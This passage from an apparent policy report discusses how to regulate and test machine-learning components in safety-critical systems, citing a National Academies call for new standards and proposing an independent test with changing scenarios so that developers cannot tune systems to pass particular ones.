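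The National Academies find that, despite progress on guidance, "new standards, regulations, and testing methods are needed". They thus consider the rules inadequate and the methods those rules would rely on unfinished, which gives some support to both sides. The committee notes that standards and regulations change slowly, and suggests using guidance documents and supervised trials in the meantime. For testing, it proposes something like a driving test, run by an independent body that keeps changing the scenarios so that developers cannot design a system to pass particular ones. Authorities would then have a common measure without having to fix its contents for a decade.

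Among the properties in the table, timing and agreement between the trained and installed network are probably ready for compulsory limits, because engineers can measure both on the finished product. Nobody can yet justify a particular limit for model mismatch or for interactions between learned components. Regulators could still require companies to measure these and publish the results, which would give a later committee data for setting limits.
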